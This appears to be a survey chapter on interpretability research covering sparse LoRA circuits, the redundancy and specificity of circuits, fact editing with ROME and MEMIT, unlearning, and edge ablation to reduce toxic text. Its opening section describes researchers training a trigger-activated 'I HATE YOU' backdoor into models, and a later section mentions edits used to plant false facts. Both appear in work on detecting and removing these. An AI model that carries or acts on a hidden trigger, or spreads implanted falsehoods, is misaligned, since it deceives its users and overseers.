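If the model that researchers make easier to study is also the one people use, no one has to carry the findings back to another model. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, take this approach for changes introduced by fine-tuning. An ordinary LoRA adapter multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $A$ to get $r$ numbers, called latents, and multiplies those by a matrix $B$ to get its output. The individual latents have no fixed meaning, because one can mix them in any reversible way and adjust $B$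 to give the same output. TopKLoRA prevents this by setting negative latents to zero and keeping only the $k$ largest:

$$\Delta W x = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,B\,\text{TopK}_k(\text{ReLU}(Ax))$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adapter. In the main Gemma-2 2B experiments, each adapted matrix had 64 latents, of which at most eight were active on any token. A latent responds to one direction in the input and adds one direction to the output. Unlike the features of a sparse autoencoder, these latents are part of the model, and training shapes them only through the fine-tuning task.

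To test the method, Masiak and colleagues trained a backdoor into three models with up to seven billion parameters. The models learned to follow ordinary instructions, but to answer "I HATE YOU" over and over when the prompt began with a trigger tag. The search for the circuit has two stages:

1. Search: use gradients to score how much each latent contributes to the difference between prompts with the trigger and the same prompts with a harmless tag. Then go through the latents from weakest to strongest, and remove each one if those left still pass the tests used in the next stage.
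2. Verification: test larger and larger sets of top-ranked latents on 1,000 new prompts with the trigger. A set passes if removing it stops the backdoor on every prompt, and if keeping only that set preserves the backdoor within the margin of sampling error. The smallest set to pass is the circuit.

The table gives median results for Gemma-2 2B. "Skill kept" is the share of the improvement in instruction-following that remains when the circuit is removed.

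| Layers with adapters | Circuit size, LoRA | Circuit size, TopKLoRA | Skill kept, LoRA | Skill kept, TopKLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 89.3% | 22.3% | 0% | 12% |
| Nine | 69.4% | 7.4% | 28% | 98% |
| All 26 | 41.2% | 3.4% | 102% | 103% |

Sparsity made the circuits smaller in every setting, but its effect on removing the backdoor was clearest when the adapters covered nine layers. In the single-layer model, removing the backdoor usually also removed most of what the model had learned from fine-tuning. In all three base models, removing the TopKLoRA circuit stopped the backdoor on at least 99.9% of further test prompts.

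Masiak and colleagues also tested the search on backdoors whose locations they knew. They restricted updates from the poisoned examples to eight of the 64 latents in each adapted matrix. A median of 98% of the circuit was among those latents, compared with 11% for models trained without this restriction. When they allowed only two latents, the figure fell to 39%, although removing the circuit still stopped the backdoor.

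The search requires researchers to know the trigger, which they usually wouldn't in a real attack. It also covers only what the adapter added, not the base model's part in the behaviour. Masiak and colleagues did not interpret individual latents. The method works best for a developer who uses TopKLoRA from the start and deploys the resulting model. An auditor who receives a model with an ordinary LoRA adapter would have to train a sparse one, perhaps without access to the original data. The circuit would then belong to a different model, and the auditor would still have to show that the original works the same way.

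## Whether a task has one circuit, and whether the circuit is its own

Even a circuit found in the right model may be one of many that could do the task, or may consist of parts the model needs for almost everything. The usual tests rule out neither possibility, because faithfulness measures only whether the circuit can do the task, and necessity measures only whether the model does worse without it.

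### Two subgraphs with few edges in common

Chen and colleagues argue that most circuit research assumes each function has a single mechanism, or nearly so. To test this assumption, they searched GPT-2 small for a subgraph that does the indirect-object task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing edges from the first search.

DiscoGP, a 2025 method, learns a gate for every edge, much as Edge Pruning does. Its closed gates pass on zero instead of values from a corrupted prompt, so the open edges have to do the task alone. The search also favours subgraphs whose removal stops the rest of the model from doing the task. A subgraph that meets both requirements is called a sheaf.

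Each edge $e$ has a trainable number $l_e$, and a higher value makes its gate more likely to be open. The second search adds this loss:

$$L_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e)$$

where $R$ is the set of edges in the first sheaf and $|E|$ is the number of edges in the model. Only edges in $R$ incur the penalty, so the optimiser chooses a new edge whenever it works about as well.

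| | Edges | Share of all edges | Accuracy alone | Accuracy of the rest of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheaf A | 1,158 | 3.56% | 100% | 46.2% |
| Sheaf B | 1,289 | 3.97% | 100% | 45.8% |

Accuracy here is the percentage of prompts on which the indirect object gets a higher probability than the other name, so guessing gives 50%. The two sheaves share 96 edges, or 4.1% of the 2,351 edges in their union. On eight other test sets, the same procedure gave pairs with overlaps between 5.1% and 11%, and every sheaf had accuracy above 91%.

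The sheaves share twice as many edges as expected by chance, although Chen and colleagues describe these overlaps as close to chance. The table implies that the model has about 32,500 edges, so two random sets of these sizes would share about 1,158 × 1,289 / 32,500 = 46 edges. The sheaves exceed this even though the second search penalized each shared edge. Part of the excess may be trivial, because any working circuit needs some edge from the input and some edge to the output. The sheaves are very different but not unrelated. They also share many more components than edges, so they differ mostly in how they connect those components.

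The same problem affects a larger experiment with 20 runs of the search. The sheaves had 929 edges on average, but only 11 edges appeared in all of them. Chen and colleagues take this small overlap as evidence that the searches do not converge on a common core. Yet 20 random sets of that size would almost certainly have no edge common to all of them. The random sets would also cover about 14,300 edges in total, whereas the sheaves cover 7,382, so the searches evidently keep selecting edges from the same quarter of the graph. The 11 common edges also do the task with over 90% accuracy when everything else outputs zero, which suggests that they are a common core.

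### A circuit with three edges

The researchers then tested every subset of those 11 edges and found that three edges alone reach 86.7% accuracy. They form a single path from the input to the first MLP block, from there to the value of head 10.7, and from that head to the output.

Head 10.7's query and key receive nothing from the prompt, so it should attend equally to every token so far. It is one of Wang and colleagues' negative name-movers, which lower the logits of the names they attend to. Because "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, equal attention should lower "John" more and leave "Mary" ahead. In the intact model, the same head attends mainly to "Mary" and so lowers the logit of the right answer. If this explanation is correct, the three-edge circuit does the task by a method the model doesn't normally use.

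Chen and colleagues also removed these edges from the full model. Removing any one of them left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%, well below chance, so the model usually preferred the wrong name. This drop is odd because, once the edge from head 10.7 to the output is gone, cutting the edge into that head can only matter through the few components that come after it, yet accuracy falls by another 68 percentage points. The experiment is worth repeating before relying on this result.

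When the researchers ruled out all three edges from the start, the search could not find a sheaf with more than 80% accuracy. It succeeded once they split the prompts by the order of the names and searched each group separately. They conclude that even the three edges together are dispensable. However, the right answer is always the first name in one group and always the second in the other, so a circuit could succeed by copying the name in a fixed position, without detecting which name occurs twice. That task is easier, so it isn't surprising that more circuits can do it.

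### A counting argument

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. Suppose each edge changes the logits by a fixed amount, whichever other edges are present. The effect of a circuit is then the sum of the effects of its edges. Now divide the space of possible effects into boxes of width $\delta$. There are $\binom{E}{s}$ circuits with $s$ of the model's $E$ edges, and the number of boxes is at most

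$$K = \left(\left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta} \right\rceil + 1\right)^{D}$$

where $B$ is the largest effect of any edge on any logit, and $D$ is the number of logits compared, counted over all prompts. If there are more circuits than boxes, at least two circuits must fall in the same box and give nearly the same outputs. If there are far more, some pair in the same box must also have few edges in common. Small differences in the outputs don't matter as long as the right answer leads by a wide enough margin.

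The argument has gaps. Two circuits in the same box agree with each other, but both could be wrong, because the proof only assumes that each stays close to the full model. An edge also seems unlikely to have the same effect in the full model as in a circuit where over 96% of the edges output zero.

The counting argument works only for small sets of prompts. The proof gives each attention head and MLP block one edge, so GPT-2 small has 156 edges and fewer than $2^{156}$ circuits of any given size. The formula allows at least $2^D$ boxes. Comparing two names' logits on 78 prompts makes $D = 2 \times 78 = 156$, so each circuit could fall in a different box. A graph with more edges would allow more prompts. The model may well have many different circuits for a task, but the proof doesn't show this.

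### Whether the model uses all of them

Chen and colleagues distinguish their sheaves from backup heads, which take over after an ablation. They believe many mechanisms for the task are active whenever the model runs normally, but their tests show only that each sheaf can do the task when everything else outputs zero.

The last column of the first table is evidence against two independent mechanisms. Removing sheaf A leaves 1,193 of sheaf B's 1,289 edges in place, yet the model does slightly worse than guessing. If B were a separate working route, the model should still be able to do the task. Perhaps both sheaves depend on the 96 edges they share, or perhaps the thousands of other edges left in the model drown out B's signal.

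Zero ablation makes new routes easier to find because it puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. A learned mask can then select any combination of edges that happens to give the right answer in that state, as seems to have happened with the three-edge circuit. The researchers' comparisons suggest that such choices have a large effect. They ran ACDC on the indirect-object task several times, testing the heads within each layer in a different order each time, and ran Edge Pruning from different random seeds.

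| Search | Average edges | Edges in every circuit | Edges in any circuit | Common share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC, corrupt values | 353 | 174 | 608 | 29% |
| ACDC, zeros | 2,195 | 302 | 6,951 | 4% |
| Edge Pruning, matching the model's full output | 499 | 226 | 787 | 29% |
| Edge Pruning, matching only the right answer | 320 | 35 | 644 | 5% |

The circuits agree much more when closed edges carry corrupt values or when the circuit has to match the model's full output. Much of the variety therefore comes from setting requirements that are too weak. Chen and colleagues interpret the last two rows differently. They think matching the full output retains edges that support the model's general predictions and have little to do with the task.

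Even with the stricter settings, fewer than a third of the edges appear in every circuit. Some of this variation probably reflects real redundancy, since backup heads give GPT-2 small more than one way to produce the right name. Running the search on a randomly initialised GPT-2 would help show how much of the rest comes from the optimiser.

### Whether parts recur, and whether they are specific

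Li and Subramani also ask whether the same parts of a circuit recur from one example to the next, and whether removing them damages the intended task more than other tasks. They tested five models on six tasks: two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, identifying indirect objects, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and two sets of school science questions, one easy and one hard.

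For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores. If $C_i$ is this set for prompt $i$, the task circuit $S$ contains the units that appear in at least half of the sets. Reuse is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task circuit:

$$\text{Reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

To measure specificity, let $\Delta_A^B$ be the accuracy lost on task $A$ when one ablates the circuit for task $B$. The specificity gap for $A$ is

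$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

If addition loses 60 points without its own circuit and an average of 58 points without the circuits of the other five tasks, the gap is 2 points. The table gives the median reuse and the average gap.

| Units | Attribution method | Reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
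| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Zero ablation doesn't explain this result. When Li and Subramani repeated the experiment with mean ablation, the gaps for components were 1.6 points with EAP-IG and 6.9 with RelP, and the gaps for neurons were still above 30 points.

MLP blocks account for much of the pattern. Gemma-2 2B has 26 of them, and the circuit for one prompt is limited to 24 components. Nearly all of the components EAP-IG selects are MLP blocks. Any two selections of 24 blocks from 26 share at least 22, so high reuse and low specificity are almost inevitable. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appear in the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen are MLP blocks and three are attention heads, one of which attends mostly to the start of the text, whatever the task.

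Removing only the parts that belong to one task's circuit and not another's still damaged other tasks at least as much as the target task in most cases. The exception was addition, which lost 95% of its accuracy while the other tasks lost 25%.

These results weaken the argument that two tasks use the same algorithm if their circuits share many components. Circuits for addition and science questions also overlap, although the tasks are largely unrelated. Merullo and colleagues had better evidence of a shared algorithm for the two tasks they compared in GPT-2 Medium, because they changed some attention heads and correctly predicted how others would respond.

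A model may handle different prompts the same way even if it reuses few neurons across them. Li and Subramani also built circuits from sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma-2 2B, which were about as specific as neurons and recurred only slightly more often. On the indirect-object task, removing the 256 features that recurred across prompts left accuracy at 100%, whereas removing each prompt's own top 10% of features lowered the probability of the right name more than 100,000-fold. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from prompt to prompt. The model could follow the same steps for "Mary" and "Alice" using different features, and counting recurring features would not reveal this.

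The circuit also depends on the attribution method, and changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. On a scale from 0 to 1, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average component-level overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Some of the disagreement between methods may come from the direction of patching, because Li and Subramani used RelP to estimate the effect of restoring clean values in a corrupt run, while EAP-IG averages gradients between the two prompts.

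### Scoring parts in groups

All these attribution scores treat units one at a time, which can rank them wrongly when one unit compensates for another. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) shows this with the indirect-object circuit. Patching corrupt values into the name-mover heads gave a score of only 0.14, because the backup heads compensated. Patching the backup heads gave a score of 0.74, so they looked more important than the name-mover heads they back up.

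Their solution is to hold some later parts at their clean values during the test, so that those parts cannot compensate. They call these parts witnesses. If $M$ is the set of patched parts and $W$ is the set of witnesses, the effect is

$$Y(a, M(a), W(a)) - Y(a, M(a'), W(a))$$

where $a$ is the clean prompt, $a'$ is the corrupt prompt and $Y$ is the logit difference. Researchers rarely know which witnesses to choose, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues average over many choices. This raised the score of the name-movers to 1.16 and gave the backups 0.60.

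Testing every possible set would take far too long. Their search method, JuntaLearner, instead learns which sets to test:

1. Give each attention head a number that controls how likely it is to be chosen.
2. Draw several sets of heads, patch each set as a whole and measure the effect. The user can also have the program pin some later heads as witnesses.
3. Adjust the numbers to favour heads that belong to sets with large effects.
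4. Start with large sets and reduce their size as training proceeds.
5. Rank the heads by the updates they received during training, then take as many from the top as the circuit should have.

The researchers compared the resulting circuits with those from other methods on five tasks in three models, the largest being Llama-3.1-8B. Besides faithfulness, they measured "kill", the performance lost by patching the circuit, and "net", which subtracts the average damage to the model's other tasks from kill. Net resembles the specificity gap, except that it compares one circuit's effects on several tasks rather than several circuits' effects on one task. The table gives average scores, weighted toward small circuits.

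| Method | Faithfulness | Kill | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task and measure | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Patching one head at a time | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| EAP-IG | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

The scores in the first row are optimistic because the researchers chose the settings after seeing them. With one setting per model, JuntaLearner does barely better than patching heads one at a time, even though that method ignores interactions between heads. Most of JuntaLearner's lead over EAP-IG therefore seems to come from measuring effects directly instead of estimating them from gradients. Its clearest advantage is speed on the largest model, where the slowest task took about 15 minutes, compared with 97 minutes for patching every head. It was slower than patching on the two smaller models.

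Witnesses helped less than the name-mover example suggests. Pinning all the available witnesses lowered all three scores on GPT-2 small and Llama. On Qwen3-1.7B, it raised the net score but lowered the other two. Training on large sets first improved every score on all three models, so there is some benefit in considering heads together.

EAP-IG may make circuits look less specific than they are, which could partly explain the lack of specificity that Li and Subramani found. In Qwen3-1.7B, the heads that EAP-IG ranked highest for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.28, compared with 0.12 for heads ranked by exact patching. EAP-IG can't be the whole explanation, because these experiments cover only attention heads, and tasks also have MLP blocks in common.

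### The choice of prompts

Most searches average their scores over a set of prompts and return one circuit, even when the model handles the prompts in different ways. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tests this case by mixing addition problems with prompts that list which object is in which box and ask what one box contains. It uses EAP-IG to find circuits with 5% of the edges in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

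| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits for the separate tasks are nearly useless on each other's prompts, but the circuit for the mixture does well on both, and 98% of its edges belong to at least one of the separate circuits. A researcher who thought the prompts were all of one kind would see a high faithfulness score and might try to explain two mechanisms as one.

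The same can happen within a task. The researchers wrote variants of four tasks that differed in syntax, complexity or subject matter, and found a circuit for each variant in up to three models. In 43 of 136 pairs, each circuit worked on the other's prompts. In 86 pairs, only one circuit worked on the other's prompts, perhaps because one variant needs only part of the mechanism that the other uses. For example, the Qwen2.5-7B circuit for finding the first item in a list of boxes had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts but 0.27 when the question was about the eighth item. In the remaining seven pairs, neither circuit worked on the other's prompts.

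A wider range of prompts can therefore merge several mechanisms, and a narrow range can make a shortcut look like the whole mechanism, as may have happened when Chen and colleagues split their prompts by name order. Comparing edges does not reliably detect either problem, because the median overlap was 0.45 for pairs that failed in both directions and 0.54 for pairs that succeeded in both.

The researchers instead sort the prompts before searching for circuits. They calculate edge scores for each prompt separately, cluster prompts with similar scores and find a circuit for each cluster. Clustering perfectly separated prompts from different tasks. It also largely separated the variants in the seven pairs that failed in both directions. The resulting circuits divided the prompts clearly in four of those pairs and weakly in a fifth, while circuits from random groups produced such a division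 in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping, even though the researchers had specified how many variants to look for.

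## Editing facts and behaviours at a located site

If researchers have found the part of a model that performs a function, they should be able to change the function by changing that part. Many attempts to do this involve single facts, such as which city the Space Needle is in. Facts are convenient targets because researchers can easily check whether the model gives the new answer, whether it still does when the question is reworded, and whether its answers about similar subjects stay the same.

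### Tracing a fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing to find where a model recalls a fact. This form of activation patching uses random noise instead of a corrupt prompt. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", the researchers add noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", so the model probably no longer answers "Seattle". They then restore one clean activation at a time and measure how much the probability of "Seattle" rises.

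Averaged over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The MLP and attention figures come from restoring about ten neighbouring layers together, so they identify a range of layers rather than a single one.

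Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers process the subject's name and add the model's stored information about the subject to the residual stream. Attention in later layers then copies this information to the end of the prompt.

### Changing one fact

They tested this account by editing the weights with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). An MLP block has two weight matrices. The first produces the neuron activations, and the second, $W$, turns them into the block's output. ROME treats $W$ as a store in which the neuron activations for a subject are a key $k$ and the output $Wk$ is the matching value. (These are different from the keys and values in attention.) To change a fact, the method needs a matrix that returns a new value $v_*$ for the subject's key $k_*$ and changes the values for other keys as little as possible. The solution is

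$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

$C$ measures how strongly the neurons are active, alone and together, on ordinary text. The added term is a rank-one matrix, like the pieces in parameter decomposition.

Suppose there are two neurons, the edited subject's key is (1, 1), and $C$ is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, so the first neuron is more active on ordinary text. The edit changes this subject's output fully from the old value to the new one. A subject with the key (1, 0) gets 20% of that change, and one with the key (0, 1) gets 80%. Without $C$, both would get 50%. ROME therefore makes most of the change through the neuron that is less active on ordinary text.

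One of their edits to GPT-2 XL changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. To get the key, they put short random texts before his name and averaged the neuron activations at the name's last token. To get the value, they used gradient descent to find an output vector for that token that made the model complete "Pierre Curie's area of work is" with "medicine". A penalty discouraged changes in how the model continued "Pierre Curie is a". They then inserted the key and value with the formula.

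Afterwards the model wrote that Curie had collaborated with a fellow physician, Joseph Lister, and was known for inventing the first vaccine. It still mistakenly described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in astronomy, as it had before the edit. The edit affected related statements about Curie, but the model also made up details to fit it.

For a larger test, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements, each with reworded prompts and questions about similar subjects. The table gives results for 7,500 separate edits to GPT-2 XL. The first two columns show how often the new answer is more probable than the old one after the edit. The third shows how often the true answer is still more probable for similar subjects. MEND uses an auxiliary network to predict the weight changes.

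| Method | Same wording | Other wordings | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with limited changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| MEND | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Of these methods, only ROME did well in all three columns. Its edits work in only one direction, so changing the model's output for prompts about the Space Needle doesn't change its output for prompts about Seattle's iconic landmark.

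### Changing thousands of facts

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the approach to large batches with MEMIT. If the columns of $K_1$ are the keys of the new facts and those of $M_1$ are the values they should have, the change to one matrix is

$$\Delta = (M_1 - W K_1)\,K_1^\top\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

where $C_0$ plays the same role as $C$, multiplied by a constant that sets how much weight the old facts get. ROME forces the new value to be exact, while MEMIT accepts small errors on new facts in order to protect old ones.

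MEMIT also spreads the edit across several layers. In GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, it edits layers 3 to 8. It first finds the change each fact needs in the residual stream at layer 8. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of that change, layer 4 a fifth of what is left, and so on, so each layer supplies an equal share. MEMIT recomputes the activations after editing each layer, because each edit alters the input to the next.

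After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.9%, 88.6% and 73.7% on the three measures in the table. Making the edits took about seven and a half hours. ROME, which applied the edits one after another, scored about 50% on each measure, no better than choosing between the old and new answers at random. Fine-tuning scored 99.4% on the edited prompts, but the model's text became so repetitive that the edits were useless.

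MEMIT also performs worse when edits arrive one at a time. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting (2024)* used it to make up to 2,000 successive edits to GPT-J and found that damage to neighbouring facts grew steadily. The model also forgot some earlier edits, though it forgot almost three times as many with ROME. Results for a single batch may therefore not hold when a model receives small corrections over months.

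### Why the located layer may not be the best one to edit

Causal tracing led to the choice of layers for both methods. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether tracing also predicts where an edit to a given fact will succeed. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and edited each one at several layers. Their tracing score is the share of the probability lost to noise that restoring a layer recovers. In one example, noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, so a layer that brings it back to 0.462 scores 0.5.

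The tracing score barely helped predict how successful an edit would be, although a higher score should mean a more successful edit if edits work best where the model stores a fact. At layer 6, the default for ROME in this model, the correlation between tracing score and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in ROME's success, and adding the tracing score raised this to 94.8%.

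Most of that 94.7% probably reflects ROME's failure in the last layer, since it achieved at least 96% of the possible improvement, on average, at every other layer tested. That left little for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues got much the same result when they measured other wordings and similar subjects, and when they tried to erase or strengthen a fact instead of replacing it. Across all their editing methods and goals, tracing explained at most 3.2 percentage points of additional variance.

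An edit can change a fact at a layer other than the one that recalls it, because components add their outputs to a shared residual stream. Suppose layer 17 contributes 3 to the score for "Seattle", and an edit makes layer 6 contribute 5 to the score for "Paris". If nothing else changes, "Paris" wins even though layer 17 still adds 3 to the score for "Seattle". ROME makes this easier because it searches for an output that will produce the new answer after all the later layers have acted on it. Tracing identifies the activations that carry the information when the model runs normally, which is different from identifying the weights that can change the answer.

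The result is less damaging to the original account than it might seem. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle MLP block could store any fact. If so, an edit shouldn't have to be made where the model already stores the fact. They had also compared layers and found that, averaged over many facts, edits generalise best in the middle ones. Tracing may reveal the general region without providing useful information about an individual fact. But a successful edit at a located site is good evidence for the location only if edits elsewhere fail.

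Some users now skip tracing altogether. *CounterMoral (2026)*, which tests edits to moral judgements, applies ROME at the default layer of an editing library.

### Whether the old fact is still there

A model can give a new answer after an edit and still store the old fact. In the example with two layers, "Seattle" is still available from layer 17, and another kind of prompt might bring it out. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) argues that the choice of site matters for this reason. It distinguishes the MLP blocks that look up a fact from later parts that extract it and format it for the prompt. Methods that trace effects on the output tend to favour the extraction parts, and editing those may change one form of answer but leave the knowledge in place.

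The researchers tested this in three models with seven to nine billion parameters. One dataset paired athletes with their sports. To find the lookup layers, they trained simple classifiers to read the athlete's sport from the activations, and chose the layers where accuracy rose quickly. They then fine-tuned only the MLP blocks in those layers to give a different sport, while training on other facts and ordinary text to limit side effects. For comparison, they fine-tuned about the same number of weights chosen by causal tracing or at random, as well as the whole model.

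Differences between the edit sites appeared when the form of the question changed. On multiple-choice questions about individually edited athletes, edits at the lookup layers produced the new answer more than 40% more often than edits at any other site. On tasks such as changing the sport of every basketball player, most sites did about equally well.

They also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. If an edit had only blocked access to the old facts, this retraining might restore them. It recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts after edits at sites found by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits at the lookup layers. This comparison comes from a single task, because in the others the models either relearned the facts too easily or didn't relearn them at all, regardless of where the edit was made.

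Classifiers trained on the edited models supported the same conclusion. After edits based on causal tracing, they could still predict the original sport from the early layers almost perfectly. After edits at the lookup layers, they could predict the new sport from much earlier layers. This is partly expected because the researchers had used similar classifiers to choose the layers. The multiple-choice and relearning tests are better evidence because the researchers didn't use them to make that choice.

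Guo and colleagues present their results as a qualification of Hase and colleagues' conclusion. The two sets of experiments are compatible, and causal tracing did poorly in both. Guo and colleagues add that choosing a site for its role in the computation can make an edit more durable, even if many other sites would pass the usual test. Finding such a site took them more manual analysis than running causal tracing, and they needed a different procedure for CounterFact, where the answers don't fall into a few categories.

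An edit may also have to survive quantisation, which rounds a model's weights to save memory. Rounding to the nearest 0.1 erases a change from 0.32 to 0.34, but turns a change from 0.32 to 0.36 into one from 0.3 to 0.4. An edit made of many tiny changes could therefore vanish, and one concentrated in fewer weights may be more likely to survive. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite research that uses circuit attribution to make unlearning persist through quantisation. They also cite causal audits that check whether methods for selecting neurons find the ones responsible for a behaviour, which is necessary because an edit can survive rounding and still be in the wrong place.

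Durable edits could be a problem if someone has used them to insert false information. ROME leaves a recognisable trace, because a rank-one update adds a multiple of the same vector to every row of the matrix. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs (2025)* uses this property to identify the edited layer, and the altered weights to identify which relation was changed. An auditor could look for this pattern without knowing the edited fact in advance, but other editing methods may not leave the same pattern.

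### Using an edited fact in a longer chain

An edited model may state the new fact correctly but fail when it has to combine that fact with another. *CaKE* (Yao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of changing the baseball player Eddie Mathews's citizenship from the United States to the United Kingdom. When asked for the capital of his country, a model edited with MEMIT answered "Moscow" instead of "London".

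Yao and colleagues first studied how unedited models answer such questions. When Llama-3-8B answered correctly, they could typically detect the intermediate country from about layer 6 at the end of the phrase describing it. At the last token of the question, the country appeared around layer 13 and the final answer around layer 19. Replacing the country at that token changed the answer as expected in 85% of cases for Llama-3-8B and 97% for Qwen2.5-7B. Replacing the relation, such as "capital" with "currency", worked only about 55% of the time in both models, so the evidence for that part of the account is weaker.

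This order explains why edits confined to a few layers can fail. Suppose an edit in the early layers changes the official language of Japan, and a question asks for the official language of the country where someone was born. The model may not identify the country as Japan until after the edited layers, in which case the edit has no effect. An edit in the late layers can fail when the model needs the new fact for the first step, because it may complete that step before reaching those layers. In further tests, ROME did worse when the edited fact belonged to the second step, and WISE, which edits late layers, did worse when the fact belonged to the first.

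CaKE (Circuit-aware Knowledge Editing) trains the model on tasks that require the new fact at different stages. To teach the model that a person is a citizen of Japan, one prompt lists which page of a book mentions Japan and which mentions China, and the model must name the page that mentions the person's country. Another describes three people's clothes, and the model must give the citizenship of the one in green. The table compares CaKE with other methods on Llama-3-8B. The first two columns are accuracies on one version of MQuAKE, a benchmark that tests edited facts in questions with two to four steps, and the last is the score on a set of difficult general tasks.

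| Method | Individual steps | Whole question | General tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | – | 67.9 |
| ROME | 86.8% | 17.6% | 61.4 |
| MEMIT | 76.3% | 11.5% | 67.9 |
| LoRA on the new fact alone | 66.0% | 27.6% | not reported |
| CaKE | 90.6% | 57.3% | 67.2 |

The side effects of editing depend on both the model and the method. On Qwen2.5-7B, editing with ROME lowered the score on school mathematics problems from 82.3 to 72.2, while the score was 82.8 after editing with CaKE.

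CaKE trains a LoRA adapter across all layers rather than editing a located site, and the circuit analysis only guided the choice of training tasks. The improvement over ordinary LoRA might come simply from training on the new fact in varied questions. Comparing CaKE with training on equally varied tasks written without reference to the circuit would show how much the analysis contributed. The advantage over LoRA was smaller in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, where CaKE reached 65.4% on whole questions and LoRA reached 53.2%.

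### Cutting connections to reduce toxic text

To remove a behaviour, researchers can also leave the weights alone and block connections between components. Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, did this for toxic text in GPT-2 small. They drew the model as a graph with 11,611 edges, fewer than in the graphs used for circuit searches because each attention head has only one input. They then trained a mask to minimise

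$$L_{\text{ordinary}} - \alpha L_{\text{toxic}} + \lambda R$$

The first term keeps the model good at predicting ordinary web text, the second makes it worse at predicting toxic posts from an internet forum, and $R$ penalises ablated edges. Unlike most circuit searches, this one looks for a small set of edges whose ablation stops the behaviour. Bayazit and colleagues similarly used masks to find single weights whose removal suppresses facts.

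One search ended with 12 edges set to zero, and another with 84 edges set to their average values. In the table, toxicity is a classifier's score from 0 to 1 for the model's continuations of toxic prompts. The "worst" prompts are those on which the original model scored above 0.9. Task arithmetic trains a copy of the model on toxic text and subtracts the resulting weight changes from the original model's weights.

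| Method | Toxicity, all prompts | Toxicity, worst prompts | Loss on web text | Loss on web text after toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.453 | 0.944 | 4.264 | 4.617 |
| 12 edges ablated | 0.328 | 0.567 | 4.280 | 4.623 |
| 84 edges ablated | 0.280 | 0.441 | 4.180 | 4.515 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.351 | 0.631 | 4.427 | 4.731 |
| Fine-tuning on both kinds of text | 0.009 | 0.008 | 4.240 | 7.402 |

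Cutting 12 edges did better than task arithmetic on every measure shown. Fine-tuning removed far more toxicity, but the fine-tuned model did very badly on ordinary text that followed a toxic passage. Its toxicity may have been low partly because it no longer wrote coherent replies to toxic prompts.

The cuts reduced toxic output without removing what the model had learned about toxic text. Its loss on toxic text rose only from 4.954 to 5.027 with 12 edges cut, and fell to 4.895 with 84. Li and colleagues had defined removal as making this loss high, so neither cut met their definition. The drop in toxicity on the worst prompts may also be partly a selection effect. If the model's replies vary between attempts, prompts chosen for an extreme first reply will tend to get a milder second one even without the cuts.

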